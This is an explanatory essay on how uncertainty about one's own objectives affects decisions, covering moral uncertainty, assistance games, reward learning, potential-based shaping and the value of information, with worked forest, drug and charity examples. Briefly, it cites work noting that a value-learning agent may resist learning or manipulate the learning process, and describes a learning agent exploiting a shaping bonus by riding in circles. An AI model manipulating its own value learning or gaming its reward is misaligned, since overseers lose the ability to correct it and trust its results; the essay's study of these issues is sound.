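# Which decisions depend on an agent's uncertainty about its own objectives

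## What does it mean to be uncertain about one's own objectives?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. Its objective is the standard by which its choices count as good or bad, and theorists usually represent it as a ranking of outcomes or a number for each outcome. Most of the theory takes the objective as settled and considers uncertainty only about the world, such as whether it will rain, a drug will work or a price will fall. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, traces this approach to Aristotle, who wrote that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means". Russell also finds it in control theory, statistics and economics, where the work starts from a quantity to maximize or minimize.

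People often have no such fixed starting point. In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, March (1978) wrote that a choice involves two guesses, one about its consequences and one about what the chooser will prefer in the future. Three kinds of agent cover most of the ways to guess about what to want.

### Three agents

A person can know all the relevant facts and still not know which moral view is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, she may not know whether she has to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. *Moral Uncertainty* argues that nearly everyone should have doubts of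 this sort, because ethics is hard, thoughtful people disagree about it, and human beings are overconfident. Subjects who claim to be 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. The book concedes that moral beliefs cannot be checked in this way, so extending the finding to ethics relies on an analogy, though a reasonable one.

A person with no moral doubts may still not know what they will want later. Ahn and Sarver (2021) give the example of someone who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak for dinner, and so prefers a restaurant that serves both. Kreps (1979) developed the formal theory of such choices in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, where a person first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. Someone who knew their future taste would value a menu only for its best dish, so a menu with that dish alone would be just as good.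 A diner who strictly prefers the menu with both dishes to either single-dish menu therefore acts as if uncertain about future tastes. This is only "as if" because Kreps infers the uncertainty from the choices, and the theory doesn't require any account of what the diner is thinking.

The remaining agent is a machine. A designer who cannot write down everything people want can give the machine several guesses instead of one. In 2011 Daniel Dewey suggested giving the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" (rules that give each outcome a number) and a probability for each, which depends on the agent's interactions so far. The quotation comes from *Value learning*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Russell has since made the idea the basis of a research programme. In it, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain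 what those are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

The mathematical form of this proposal is the assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, the rule that assigns numbers to situations and actions. The robot starts with probabilities over the possible reward functions and updates them as it watches the human act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses this setup. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round, but assumes that the players' actions do not affect those changes. In other versions, the robot must learn from a human who, like the undecided diner, does not know their own preferences.

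These agents differ most in how they can expect to find out what their objectives are. The diner will know by evening. The robot can learn by watching, and in some designs by asking. Alice may think about distant strangers for forty years and still be as uncertain as when she started.

### Credences, candidate objectives and expected value

All of them can describe their situation in the same terms. Each has a set of candidate objectives, meaning complete rankings or value functions, any one of which might be the right one. Each gives every candidate a credence, which is a probability between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. To find the expected value of an act, the agent multiplies its value under each candidate by the credence in that candidate and adds the results:

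EV(act) = p₁V₁(act) + p₂V₂(act) + …

Here p₁ is the credence in the first candidate, and V₁ is the act's value under that candidate. Computing this sum for every act gives a new value function, the averaged objective.

A medical case from MacAskill and colleagues illustrates the sum. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole vial would save her life but leave her with a disability, at a welfare of 50 on a scale where full health is 100. Giving Charlotte the whole vial would cure her completely, at 100. If Susan splits it, both survive with a welfare of 49 each. She is sure that the right thing is to add up welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Moral philosophers call the resulting numbers choiceworthiness,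 the strength of a theory's reasons for an option.

| | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully | Expected value at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting comes out well ahead, although neither moral view ranks it first. MacAskill and colleagues think Susan would be reckless to do anything else.

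Some philosophers doubt that Susan has a further question to answer. Their worry, which Brian Weatherson has stated, is that she ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires, regardless of her uncertainty about which theory that is. *Moral Uncertainty* replies that Susan can conclude that she ought to split the drug without becoming any less confident in the two views, both of which forbid it. The "ought" in her conclusion must therefore be a different one, relative to what she believes. This seems right as far as it goes. Even someone who refuses to call it a moral "ought" has to grant that Susan must do something in the next few minutes, and that some ways of choosing are more sensible than others.

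### How this differs from uncertainty about facts

Uncertainty about objectives and uncertainty about facts look alike in a decision table. Susan's case is a variation on an older one by Frank Jackson, in which a doctor does not know which of two diseases a patient has. One drug would cure the first disease but kill a patient with the second, another would do the reverse, and a third would nearly cure either. The table has the same structure as Susan's, and the cautious drug is the best choice for the same reason. An objective can even depend on a fact. LessWrong's *Moral uncertainty* describes an agent for which eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a reason to study political history before deciding whether to eat cake.

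The analogy between moral and factual uncertainty fails in several places, including the role of evidence. A blood test might reveal a disease, but no test measures the moral weight of a chimpanzee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that many thought experiments in ethics give the agent perfect information. In the trolley problem, the agent knows that turning the trolley will kill one person and leaving it will kill five, yet people still disagree about what the agent should do.

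Learning about one's own aims also affects the learner differently from learning facts. A driver who hears that a bridge is closed can take another road to the same place, but an agent that discovers its aim was mistaken has to drop it, which is a loss by the standard of that aim. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) makes this the main contrast between learning values and learning facts. The agent already has values while it is acquiring others, and the old ones can affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process.

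The averaged objective averages only the values that the candidate objectives give to each outcome. It keeps the whole spread of possible outcomes, which makes it far less dangerous than planning around an average outcome. A traveller who plans around the average journey time to the airport, for example, will miss many flights, and arriving late is much worse than arriving early.

Finally, an agent's list of candidate objectives may leave out distinctions that the agent draws only after reflection. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first each sees only two options, dividing it or fighting over it, and has no preference between them. On reflection, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds, and the baker that he wants the rind for its zest. Neither had distinguished between the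 parts of the orange before, so neither had been weighing fully formed objectives against each other. London and Mohseni therefore give their agent probabilities over how her valuations might settle after reflection. They also discuss the philosopher Isaac Levi, who allowed that there might be no single correct way to trade off a person's values against each other, however long the person reflects.

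*The Specification Trap* (2025) uses that possibility as an objection to assistance games, which can represent doubt about which utility function a person has but not doubt about whether the person has one. The objection is fair, and it applies to anyone who reasons with credences over complete candidate objectives, including Susan. The method is still useful, because many real choices depend on a few rival standards that a person could write out, and the method can be applied to those.

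### One forest and three questions

The trustee of a forest must decide whether to fell it or leave it. Felling is worth +10 under objective A, which might be the beneficiaries' income, and −8 under objective B, which might be the forest's survival. Leaving it is worth 0 under both, and the trustee has a credence of 0.5 in each objective.

| | Objective A (credence 0.5) | Objective B (credence 0.5) | Averaged objective |
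|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | +10 | −8 | +1 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trustee could be any of the agents above: someone torn between two views of what a trustee owes, an owner who cannot say which they will care about in ten years, or a program managing the land for people whose wishes it only partly knows. We assume that the numbers share one scale, so a gain of 10 under A is larger than a loss of 8 under B. This is a strong assumption for rival moral theories, and we accept it only until we examine it later.

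People who ask whether the trustee's uncertainty "matters" may mean any of three questions, and the answers can differ. One is whether the candidate objectives disagree about the best act. Here they do, since A favours felling and B favours leaving. When they do not, there is little to work out. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. One moral view she finds plausible is indifferent between the dishes and the other favours the risotto, so she can order the risotto without weighing the views against each other.

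A separate question is whether a change in credences would change the choice. At even credence, felling is better than leaving by one point, but leaving would be better if the trustee's credence in A fell below 4/9, or about 0.44. The credence at which the best choice switches is called the threshold credence, and the trustee is close to it. Susan is not close to a threshold. Her two moral views conflict sharply over whom to save, but splitting the drug is best for any credence in the full value of chimpanzee welfare between about 2% and 96%.

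The last question, which the rest of this report addresses, is whether an agent that remains uncertain about its objectives chooses differently from one that is certain of their average. If a colleague of the trustee were certain that felling the forest is worth +1 and leaving it is worth 0, the colleague would fell it, and so does the trustee. A decision is sensitive to the uncertainty only if the two would choose differently, so this one is not sensitive, even though the objectives conflict and the credences are near the threshold. A lemma in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) shows that the same holds for any agent that maximises expected value and will learn nothing more.

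Decision analysts use a similar phrase with a different meaning. In *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025), "decision sensitivity" is how much an agent could expect to gain from the better decisions that full knowledge of an uncertain factor would allow. By that measure the trustee's uncertainty matters, since anyone who knew that B was right would leave the trees standing. But if nobody can supply that knowledge, the trustee still fells them.

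In a footnote to Susan's case, MacAskill and colleagues let her pay $5 for a letter from her future self, written after sustained moral reflection, that explains her considered view of chimpanzees and the reasons for it. If the letter would settle the question, she would then give the whole vial to either Anne or Charlotte, depending on the answer. The expected value would be 75 (the average of 50 and 100), against 73.5 for splitting the drug now, so she should buy the letter if $5 is worth less to her than 1.5 units of welfare. A doctor certain of the averaged objective, on which a chimpanzee's welfare counts exactly half, would split the drug and have no use for the letter, so the purchase is a sensitive decision. This is true even though the two moral views agree about the purchase. On either view alone, the letter would be a waste of $5, because Susan would give the whole vial to the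 patient that view favours.

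## When does uncertainty about the objective make no difference?

The trustee fells the forest, and so does a colleague who is certain of the averaged objective. They would still agree if the numbers were different, or if there were a hundred acts and twenty candidate objectives. A short proof shows why, and exceptions can arise only where one of its assumptions fails.

### The averaging result

Suppose an agent is choosing a policy, a complete plan for what to do in every situation it may meet. Policy π leads to outcome o with probability P(o | π), and candidate objective i gives that outcome the value Vᵢ(o). If the agent's credence in candidate i is pᵢ, the expected value of the policy is

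EV(π) = Σᵢ pᵢ [ Σₒ P(o | π) Vᵢ(o) ]

The part in brackets is the policy's expected value if candidate i is right. Since the whole expression is a sum of products, the agent can add the terms in another order and get the same total:

EV(π) = Σₒ P(o | π) [ Σᵢ pᵢ Vᵢ(o) ]

The part in brackets is now the value of outcome o under the averaged objective. Because expectations are linear, every policy has the same expected value for the uncertain agent as for an agent certain of the average, so the same policy is best for both. In the forest case, felling is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 and leaving is worth 0, whichever way the trustee calculates it.

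The proof does not depend on pᵢ being a probability. Another trustee might be sure that the beneficiaries' income and the forest's survival both matter, each with a weight of one half. This trustee would do the same arithmetic and fell the forest. Credences and weights differ in their effect only when evidence arrives. Discovering that B is right would raise the first trustee's credence in B to 1 but leave the second trustee's weights unchanged.

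LessWrong's *Moral uncertainty* gives the extreme example of an agent whose true utility function depends on how a fair quantum coin landed inside a sealed box that was then destroyed with explosives. If the agent thinks it can never learn the result, it will act as if it were certain of the equally weighted average of the two possible utility functions. The entry concludes that moral uncertainty functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. That condition is too weak, because the agent also needs some chance of making the observation early enough to affect what it does. If Alice has to spend or donate her £20 tonight, an insight about distant strangers that she might have in ten years can't affect her choice.

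*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proved a version of the result for machines that learn by watching an expert. The machine tries to infer the expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour, which is rarely enough to identify a single one. In one example, the same behaviour fits at least three reward functions, each with the high reward in a different place. So the machine assigns a probability to each reward function and then has to pick a policy.

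Ramachandran and Amir want the policy with the smallest expected shortfall from the best policy under the true reward function. Searching for it directly is difficult, but the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, where the weights depend on how often and how soon the policy visits that state. The policy's expected value is therefore the same weighted sum of the average rewards, so the machine only has to solve one ordinary planning problem using those averages. They state this result for a family of ways to combine the shortfalls from different starting states, but their proof only works if the shortfalls are added up. A machine that minimized only the largest shortfall could sometimes do better with another policy.

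### What the proof assumes

The agent must maximise expected value. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, for example, cannot always reorder the sum like this. The candidate objectives' values must also be on the same scale, or adding them is meaningless.

The remaining assumption is that what happens does not depend on which objective is right, since the proof uses the same probabilities P(o | π) for every candidate. Learning breaks this assumption. Suppose the trustee can wait a week and read the founder's diary, which will settle whether A or B is right. Under the policy "wait, read, then decide", the trustee fells the forest if A is right and leaves it standing if B is right. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 to the trustee, but only 1 to the colleague, who would fell the forest whatever was in the diary. The diary makes no difference if the trustee has to decide today,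 or if nothing in it could change the trustee's mind.

The assumption can fail even when the trustee learns nothing before deciding. Suppose timber will sell for either double the usual price or nothing, with equal chances, so felling is still worth 10 on average under A. But A is the right objective only in a slump, when timber sells for nothing and the beneficiaries need the income, and B is right the rest of the time. Felling is therefore worth 0 if A is right and −8 if B is right. Its expected value is now −4, so the trustee should leave the trees alone, although the half-and-half average of A and B still puts felling at +1.

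*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a kind of averaging that gets such cases right. The paper considers agents that cannot see how well they are doing, such as a donor in Dominica who pays for malaria prevention in Africa and never sees the result. The method replaces the hidden reward with its expected value given everything the agent has done and observed so far. In the timber example, a high price shows that B is right, so felling scores −8, and a price of zero shows that A is right, so felling scores 0. This gives the correct average, −4.

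This kind of averaging preserves the expected value of every policy, even when the agent learns along the way. However, the resulting objective changes with the evidence, so it still contains the uncertainty. An agent with that objective would buy Susan's letter and read the founder's diary. Comparing the trustee with a colleague who is certain about the objective can therefore reveal that a decision is sensitive to uncertainty only if the colleague's objective is the fixed average.

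### Compromises and regret

Credences still matter under the averaging result. Suppose the trustee can also thin the forest by selling only some of the trees.

| | Objective A (credence 0.5) | Objective B (credence 0.5) | Averaged objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | +10 | −8 | +1 |
| Thin | +6 | −1 | +2.5 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with Susan's vial, the option with the highest expected value is not the best under either objective. Thinning has the highest expected value for any credence in A between 1/7 and 7/11, or about 0.14 and 0.64. Someone who acted only on the more probable objective would never thin the forest. At a credence of 0.6 in A, that person would fell it, which has an expected value of 2.8, compared with 3.2 for thinning.

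Ramachandran and Amir use the average reward function partly for this reason. In their problems, the probability distribution over reward functions usually has several peaks, and the highest peak represents the whole distribution poorly. They tested their method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, and its policies did substantially better than those of an earlier method that returned a single reward function.

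Averaging hides how much the agent loses by not knowing its true objective. This loss, called regret, is the difference between what the best choice would have achieved under that objective and what the agent's choice achieved. In the original forest case, with no thinning, someone who knew the truth would get 10 if A is right and 0 if B is right, an average of 5. The trustee can expect only 1, so the expected regret is 4. The colleague expects no regret, because felling is the best act by the only standard the colleague has.

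In Kosoy's example, one action always leads to a state worth 1 and another always leads to a state worth 0. The agent doesn't know which is which, considers both possibilities equally likely, and sees the same thing whatever it does. The starting state is worth ½. If each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, every policy has an expected total of 5, while an agent that knew the right action would get 9.5, so the expected regret is 4.5. Averaging the reward over the two possibilities makes every state worth ½, so the informed agent also gets 5 and the regret disappears. The uncertain agent does no better than before, but it is now compared with an agent that knows how the world works and still has to treat the reward as unknown.

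None of this affects the choice between policies. The trustee's benchmark of 5 is the same whether the trustee cuts down the forest or leaves it, so the act with the highest expected value also has the lowest expected regret. The size of the regret matters when deciding whether it is worth finding out more.

### Objectives that differ without changing any choice

Sometimes an agent doesn't need to average over its candidate objectives, because the same policy is best under all of them. In the simplest case, two objectives differ only in their units or their zero point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every final outcome, doesn't change the ranking of policies.

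In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a less obvious case, for agents that collect rewards step by step. A designer may add extra rewards to help such an agent learn, but these can change what it is best to do. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. Repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose learning agent behaved similarly, riding in circles around its starting point.

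The remedy is to charge 3 for every move away from the goal. A step forward and a step back then costs 2, as it did before the designer added anything. More generally, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward for a move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step the agent has to wait for it. In Klassen's example γ is 1, and the potential rises from 0 at the start to 9 at the goal. Intermediate gains and losses cancel, so every route from the start to the goal earns exactly 9 extra points and the best route stays the best. Ng and colleagues called this potential-based shaping. They also proved that adding any other form of reward can lead to a worse policy in some environments. Even adding a constant can do so if the agent chooses how many moves to make. With 2 points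 added to every move, the bicycle would earn 1 point per move, so its score would keep rising as long as it kept moving.

Units matter more when an agent is uncertain between several objectives than when it has only one. If the values under B double, a trustee certain of B still leaves the forest standing. But for the uncertain trustee, the value of felling drops from 1 to 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 16 = −3, and the decision changes. Adding a constant to every outcome under B would not change the decision, because it would shift the averages for felling and leaving by the same amount. Potential-based shaping of one candidate doesn't change the decision either, for a similar reason. The averaging result therefore requires the candidates to share a unit, but not a zero point.

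*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines when a machine can safely remain unsure about a reward function it is learning. It can do so if all the reward functions that the data cannot distinguish give the same result in the intended use. Most of the data sources studied in the paper meet this condition when the use is finding the best policy in a fixed environment.

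Error-free comparisons, where a person always picks the better of two courses of events, can fail to give a machine enough information. They show the order of the options but not the size of the differences between them, and the machine needs the sizes when its actions have uncertain results. Comparisons from someone who makes mistakes can be more informative if that person makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, because the frequency of the mistakes then shows how large the differences are. This depends on the exact pattern of errors and on having unlimited data.

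Uncertainty that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose one reward function gives 10 if newly planted saplings survive and 0 if they die, and another gives 4 if they survive and 6 if they die. Where half of all saplings survive, planting is worth 5 under both, so it beats an alternative worth 4.5. On wetter land where 90% survive, planting is worth 9 under the first and 4.2 under the second, so it beats the alternative only under the first. Skalse and colleagues prove the much stronger result that, when rewards can depend on an action's result and the chances of the possible results change, many kinds of data place no limit on what the action is worth in the new environment. An agent that has found its uncertainty harmless therefore needs to check again when its environment changes.

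### The same argument about medical treatments

Health economists make a parallel argument about factual uncertainty. Claxton (1999) argued in *The irrelevance of inference* that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. Net benefit is the value of the health gained minus the extra cost. Dakin and Wordsworth summarise the argument in *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*. The choice of treatment now should depend on the averages, and uncertainty should mainly guide decisions about further research. The reason, according to *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020), is that the health service cannot defer choosing a treatment. Keeping the old treatment is also a choice, and wrongly keeping it is as bad as wrongly replacing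 it.

Dakin and Wordsworth apply this to a Scottish trial of treatments for unexplained infertility. Insemination led to about six more live births per 100 women than no treatment, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Each additional birth cost £5,604, and earlier surveys had put the value of a birth at £10,000 or more, so on Claxton's argument the health service should pay for insemination. An analyst who took the non-significant difference to be zero would instead recommend no treatment, because it is cheaper.

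The quality of the evidence still matters, but only through its effect on the average. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, considers an innovation that costs $10,000. Before seeing a study, the decision-maker thinks the benefit is probably within about $100,000 of zero. If the study's estimate has a standard error of $10,000, the decision-maker should adopt the innovation when the estimate is above $10,100. If the standard error is $100,000, the estimate has to be above $20,000, because a noisier estimate is less reliable. A conventional 5% significance test would require about $19,600 in the first case and $196,000 in the second.

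The exceptions to Claxton's rule come from choices that the health service will face later. *The performance of a Bayesian value-based sequential clinical trial design* covers a trial of hydroxychloroquine in which the drug and the placebo performed almost equally. If switching to the drug costs nothing, any average net benefit above £0 justifies adopting it, and about 45% of the simulated reruns of the trial ended slightly above £0. But switching is rarely free, because clinics may have to buy equipment, rewrite guidelines and move patients to a new treatment, then do it all again if the next trial reverses the result.

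Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of ...*, set out two such exceptions for NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service in England on treatments. If approving a treatment would make further research impossible, it may be better to allow it only in research studies, even if it looks cost-effective on average. If a treatment has large costs that can't be recovered, restricting it to research or even rejecting it may be better than approving it, even if research could continue after approval. Waiting also harms patients who get the worse treatment while the data come in, and *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* counts the health they lose.

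Dakin and Wordsworth also discuss a trial in which the doubt was partly about the objective. It compared steroid nasal sprays with a placebo for children with glue ear. The steroids looked like good value at £347 per additional child cured. But they cost slightly more than the placebo and produced slightly fewer quality-adjusted life-years, a standard unit that combines length and quality of life. Dakin and Wordsworth suggest that a health service might allow the sprays only in research if the expected gain from more evidence exceeds its cost, after accounting for the costs of adopting the treatment and later withdrawing it.

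## How can one test whether a particular decision is sensitive?

One can test any decision for sensitivity by comparing the value of more evidence with what it would take to get it, as in the suggestion about the nasal sprays. Once an agent has allowed for any link between its objective and the facts, as in the timber price example, uncertainty about the objective affects its choice only if it might learn something before acting that could change that choice, and the expected improvement is large enough to justify learning it. Working all this out can take a lot of effort, but a short calculation is often enough to show that the uncertainty makes no difference.

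### Finding the threshold credence

The quickest check is to find the threshold credence. If p is the trustee's credence in objective A, felling the forest is worth

10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8

and leaving it is worth 0, which gives the threshold of 8/18, or about 0.44. More generally, if one act is better than another by G under A and worse by L under B, the threshold is

p* = L / (G + L)

The trustee's credence of 0.5 is a little above the threshold, so the decision would change only if something pushed the credence below it. Suppose the only person left to consult is a cousin of the founder, whose memories could lower the credence to 0.47 at most, which is still above the threshold. The trustee would fell the forest whatever the cousin remembered, so there is no point in calling.

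The threshold depends only on the ratio of G to L, so it doesn't measure how much is at stake. If we divided every value in the forest table by ten, the threshold would still be 0.44, but the trustee would gain a tenth as much from choosing correctly. So a credence close to the threshold is a reason to do the next calculation, but not yet a reason to investigate.

### The value of a perfect answer

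Now suppose that an adviser could tell the trustee for certain which objective is right. The value of this perfect information is the expected value of choosing after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of choosing now:

Value of perfect information = Σᵢ pᵢ maxₐ Vᵢ(a) − maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ Vᵢ(a)

Here maxₐ means the value of the best available act. In the forest case, choosing after the answer is worth 5 and choosing now is worth 1, so the answer is worth 4, which equals the trustee's expected regret. Multiplying the probability that the answer changes the act (0.5) by the gain when it does (8) gives the same number.

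Learning more about the objective is worth at most 4 to the trustee. If the cheapest investigation costs 5, the trustee should fell the forest without investigating. If an investigation that would fully reveal the objective costs 2, the trustee should pay for it. A colleague certain of the averaged objective would not, so the decision whether to investigate is sensitive to uncertainty about the objective.

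The value of a perfect answer depends on p, the trustee's credence in A. Below the threshold, the trustee would otherwise leave the forest alone, and learning that A is right would bring a gain of 10, so the answer is worth 10p. Above it, the trustee would otherwise fell the forest, and learning that B is right would prevent a loss of 8, so the answer is worth 8(1 − p). The answer is worth about 4.4 at the threshold, where its value is highest, and only 0.4 when p is 0.95.

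A good compromise also makes the answer less valuable. If the trustee can thin the forest, the best choice without the answer is worth 2.5 instead of 1, so learning the answer adds only 2.5 instead of 4. Similarly, Susan's letter was worth only 1.5 units of welfare because splitting the drug already did almost as well as knowing the truth.

### Answers that would not change the act

MacAskill and colleagues explain the calculation with an ice-cream seller, Jonny, who can reserve a beach stall for $10. He will take $50 if the day is sunny and nothing if it rains, and he thinks the two are equally likely. Reserving the stall is worth $15 on average, so he would do it without a forecast. A perfect forecast of sun would change nothing, but a forecast of rain would save him $10, so the forecast is worth $5 to him. If he could sell forty cones even in the rain, he would reserve the stall either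 way and the forecast would be worthless. It would also be worthless if he were too lazy ever to reserve a stall. (The example ignores any peace of mind he might get from knowing.)

The general formula covers any source of information, whether or not it is reliable:

Value of information = Σₛ P(s) maxₐ E[V(a) | s] − maxₐ E[V(a)]

Here s is a possible answer, and E[V(a) | s] is the expected value of act a after the agent has heard that answer. If felling the forest is the best act after every answer, the first term is the value of felling averaged over the answers. That average equals the value of felling today, so the difference is zero. If another act would be better after some answer, the agent can switch to it after that answer and fell the forest after the others, which makes the first term larger. The difference is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer.

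The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if the information might lead the agent to a better act. Philosophers now call this result Good's theorem.

"Free" here also means that the agent loses nothing by waiting. The theorem also assumes that the same acts will still be available after the agent learns the answer, and that learning it does not itself affect how well they turn out. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls "clearly false" the unqualified claim that an informed decision is always at least as good as an uninformed one. For example, a guest of honour who finds out about a surprise party may plan the evening better but enjoy it less.

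The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected value, both now and later, and revises its credences by conditioning, which means adopting the credences it previously held on the supposition that the answer was true. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) partly relaxes these assumptions by extending the theorem to evidence that the agent does not learn for certain, such as a page of the founder's diary glimpsed in bad light. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem fails for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing rules for how they should choose. Some agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can also have reason to refuse free information.

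MacAskill and colleagues apply the same formula to moral information, which they define as anything that should change a person's credence in a basic moral claim, such as an argument, an intuition or an experience. Good's theorem applies to this information if the person treats it as evidence. Someone who expects to agree with whichever speaker is more charming isn't treating the speakers' arguments as evidence, and may do better not to hear them.

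### Learning the answer to one question

Few sources resolve all of an agent's uncertainty, so it helps to know which question is worth investigating. The agent can calculate the value of answering a single question by applying the general formula to its possible answers while remaining uncertain about the rest.

Suppose that, under A, felling is worth 16 if timber prices are high and 4 if they are low. The two are equally likely, and prices have no connection with which objective is right. Felling is still worth 10 on average under A and −8 under B. If the trustee learns only that prices are high, felling is worth 0.5 × 16 − 0.5 × 8 = 4. If the trustee learns only that prices are low, it is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 8 = −2, and the trustee should leave the forest alone. A price forecast therefore raises the expected value of the decision by 1, from 1 to 2, whereas the founder's diary raises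 it by 4.

The diary and the forecast together are also worth 4. Once the trustee has read the diary, the forecast is useless, because felling is right at either price under A and wrong at either price under B. An agent therefore has to value each piece of information given what it will already know, and can't just add up their separate values.

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* describes the same problem in a choice between three Swiss sites for storing nuclear waste. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. A geological factor might greatly affect that probability without changing which site is best, while a factor with a smaller effect might be more likely to change the choice. Further research should concentrate on the factors more likely to change the choice. The paper also advises analysts to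 average over anything that no one can find out in time, such as the highest flood a levee will face, before they work out the value of learning the rest. The quantum coin in the destroyed box is another such unknown.

In ordinary sensitivity analysis, an analyst often changes one input at a time and flags it if a plausible value would change the best choice. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, objected that such methods measure only how likely the best choice is to change, not how much the decision maker would gain by changing it, which is often very little. They compared the usual measures with the expected value of perfect information on three published problems and concluded that the usual measures can greatly overstate sensitivity.

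Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, give detailed figures for one medical decision, the treatment of a throat cancer. The best option, surgery followed by radiation, offered patients 108 extra weeks of life, adjusted for quality. The original analysts had flagged five inputs:

- the risk of dying in surgery
- the chance of disease-free survival after surgery
- the improvement in that chance from adding radiation
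- the quality of life after surgery
- the quality of life after radiation

Learning the exact value of any one of these inputs would have gained less than about nine days, or 1.2% of the 108 weeks. The most valuable single input to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the analysts had not flagged. Learning all the uncertain inputs would have gained about six weeks, or 5.6%.

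Felli and Hazen say this fits their finding that conventional analyses typically overstate sensitivity. The exact figures depend on probability distributions they chose using the ranges in the original study. Whether nine days is a small gain also depends on who is deciding. Nine days may not justify a delay for one patient, but for a hospital that expects to treat a thousand such patients, the gain would add up to almost 25 years.

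### Information that may be wrong

Most sources of advice about objectives are fallible. Suppose a historian who has studied the founder identifies the right objective with probability r, whichever one it is. If the historian favours A, the trustee's credence in A should become

rp / [rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)]

With p at 0.5, this is r. If r is 0.8 and the historian favours A, felling is worth 18 × 0.8 − 8 = 6.4. If the historian favours B, the trustee's credence in A falls to 0.2 and the trustee keeps the forest. The two answers are equally likely, so the consultation is worth 0.5 × 6.4 − 1 = 2.2, a little over half the value of a perfect answer. Its value reaches zero when r is 5/9, or about 0.56, because an answer in favour of B then only lowers the trustee's credence in A to the threshold of 4/9.

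MacAskill and colleagues consider a case with much more at stake, in which the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give away. If she gives it to a charity that distributes malaria nets, it will provide one quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) for every $100, or 100,000 in all. If she gives it to campaigns against caged egg production, farms will raise 3,800 hens outside cages instead of in them for every $100. Each hen lives for about a year.

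She is 99% certain that the hens' conditions have no moral value. Her remaining 1% credence is in a view on which the improvement for each hen is worth a hundredth of a QALY, so the campaigns would do as much good as 3.8 million QALYs. Their expected value is therefore 38,000 QALYs, less than the nets' 100,000, and she should choose the nets. Her credence is well below the threshold of about 2.6% (100,000 / 3,800,000) above which the campaigns would be the better choice.

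Even so, a perfect answer would be very valuable. It has a 1% chance of leading her to do 3.7 million QALYs' worth of additional good and would otherwise change nothing, so the expected gain is 37,000 QALYs. She can buy a QALY for $100, so she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the answer, on top of the $10 million grant. If the $10 million had to cover both, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of it on the answer.

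She cannot get a perfect answer, but she could read what philosophers have written about animals and see which side the arguments favour. The value of doing so depends on how often she thinks the side favoured by philosophical arguments is right.

| Reliability of philosophical argument | Chance that it favours the hens | Her credence if it does | Value of investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | $3.7 million |
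| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | about $2.3 million |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | about $299,000 |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | nothing |

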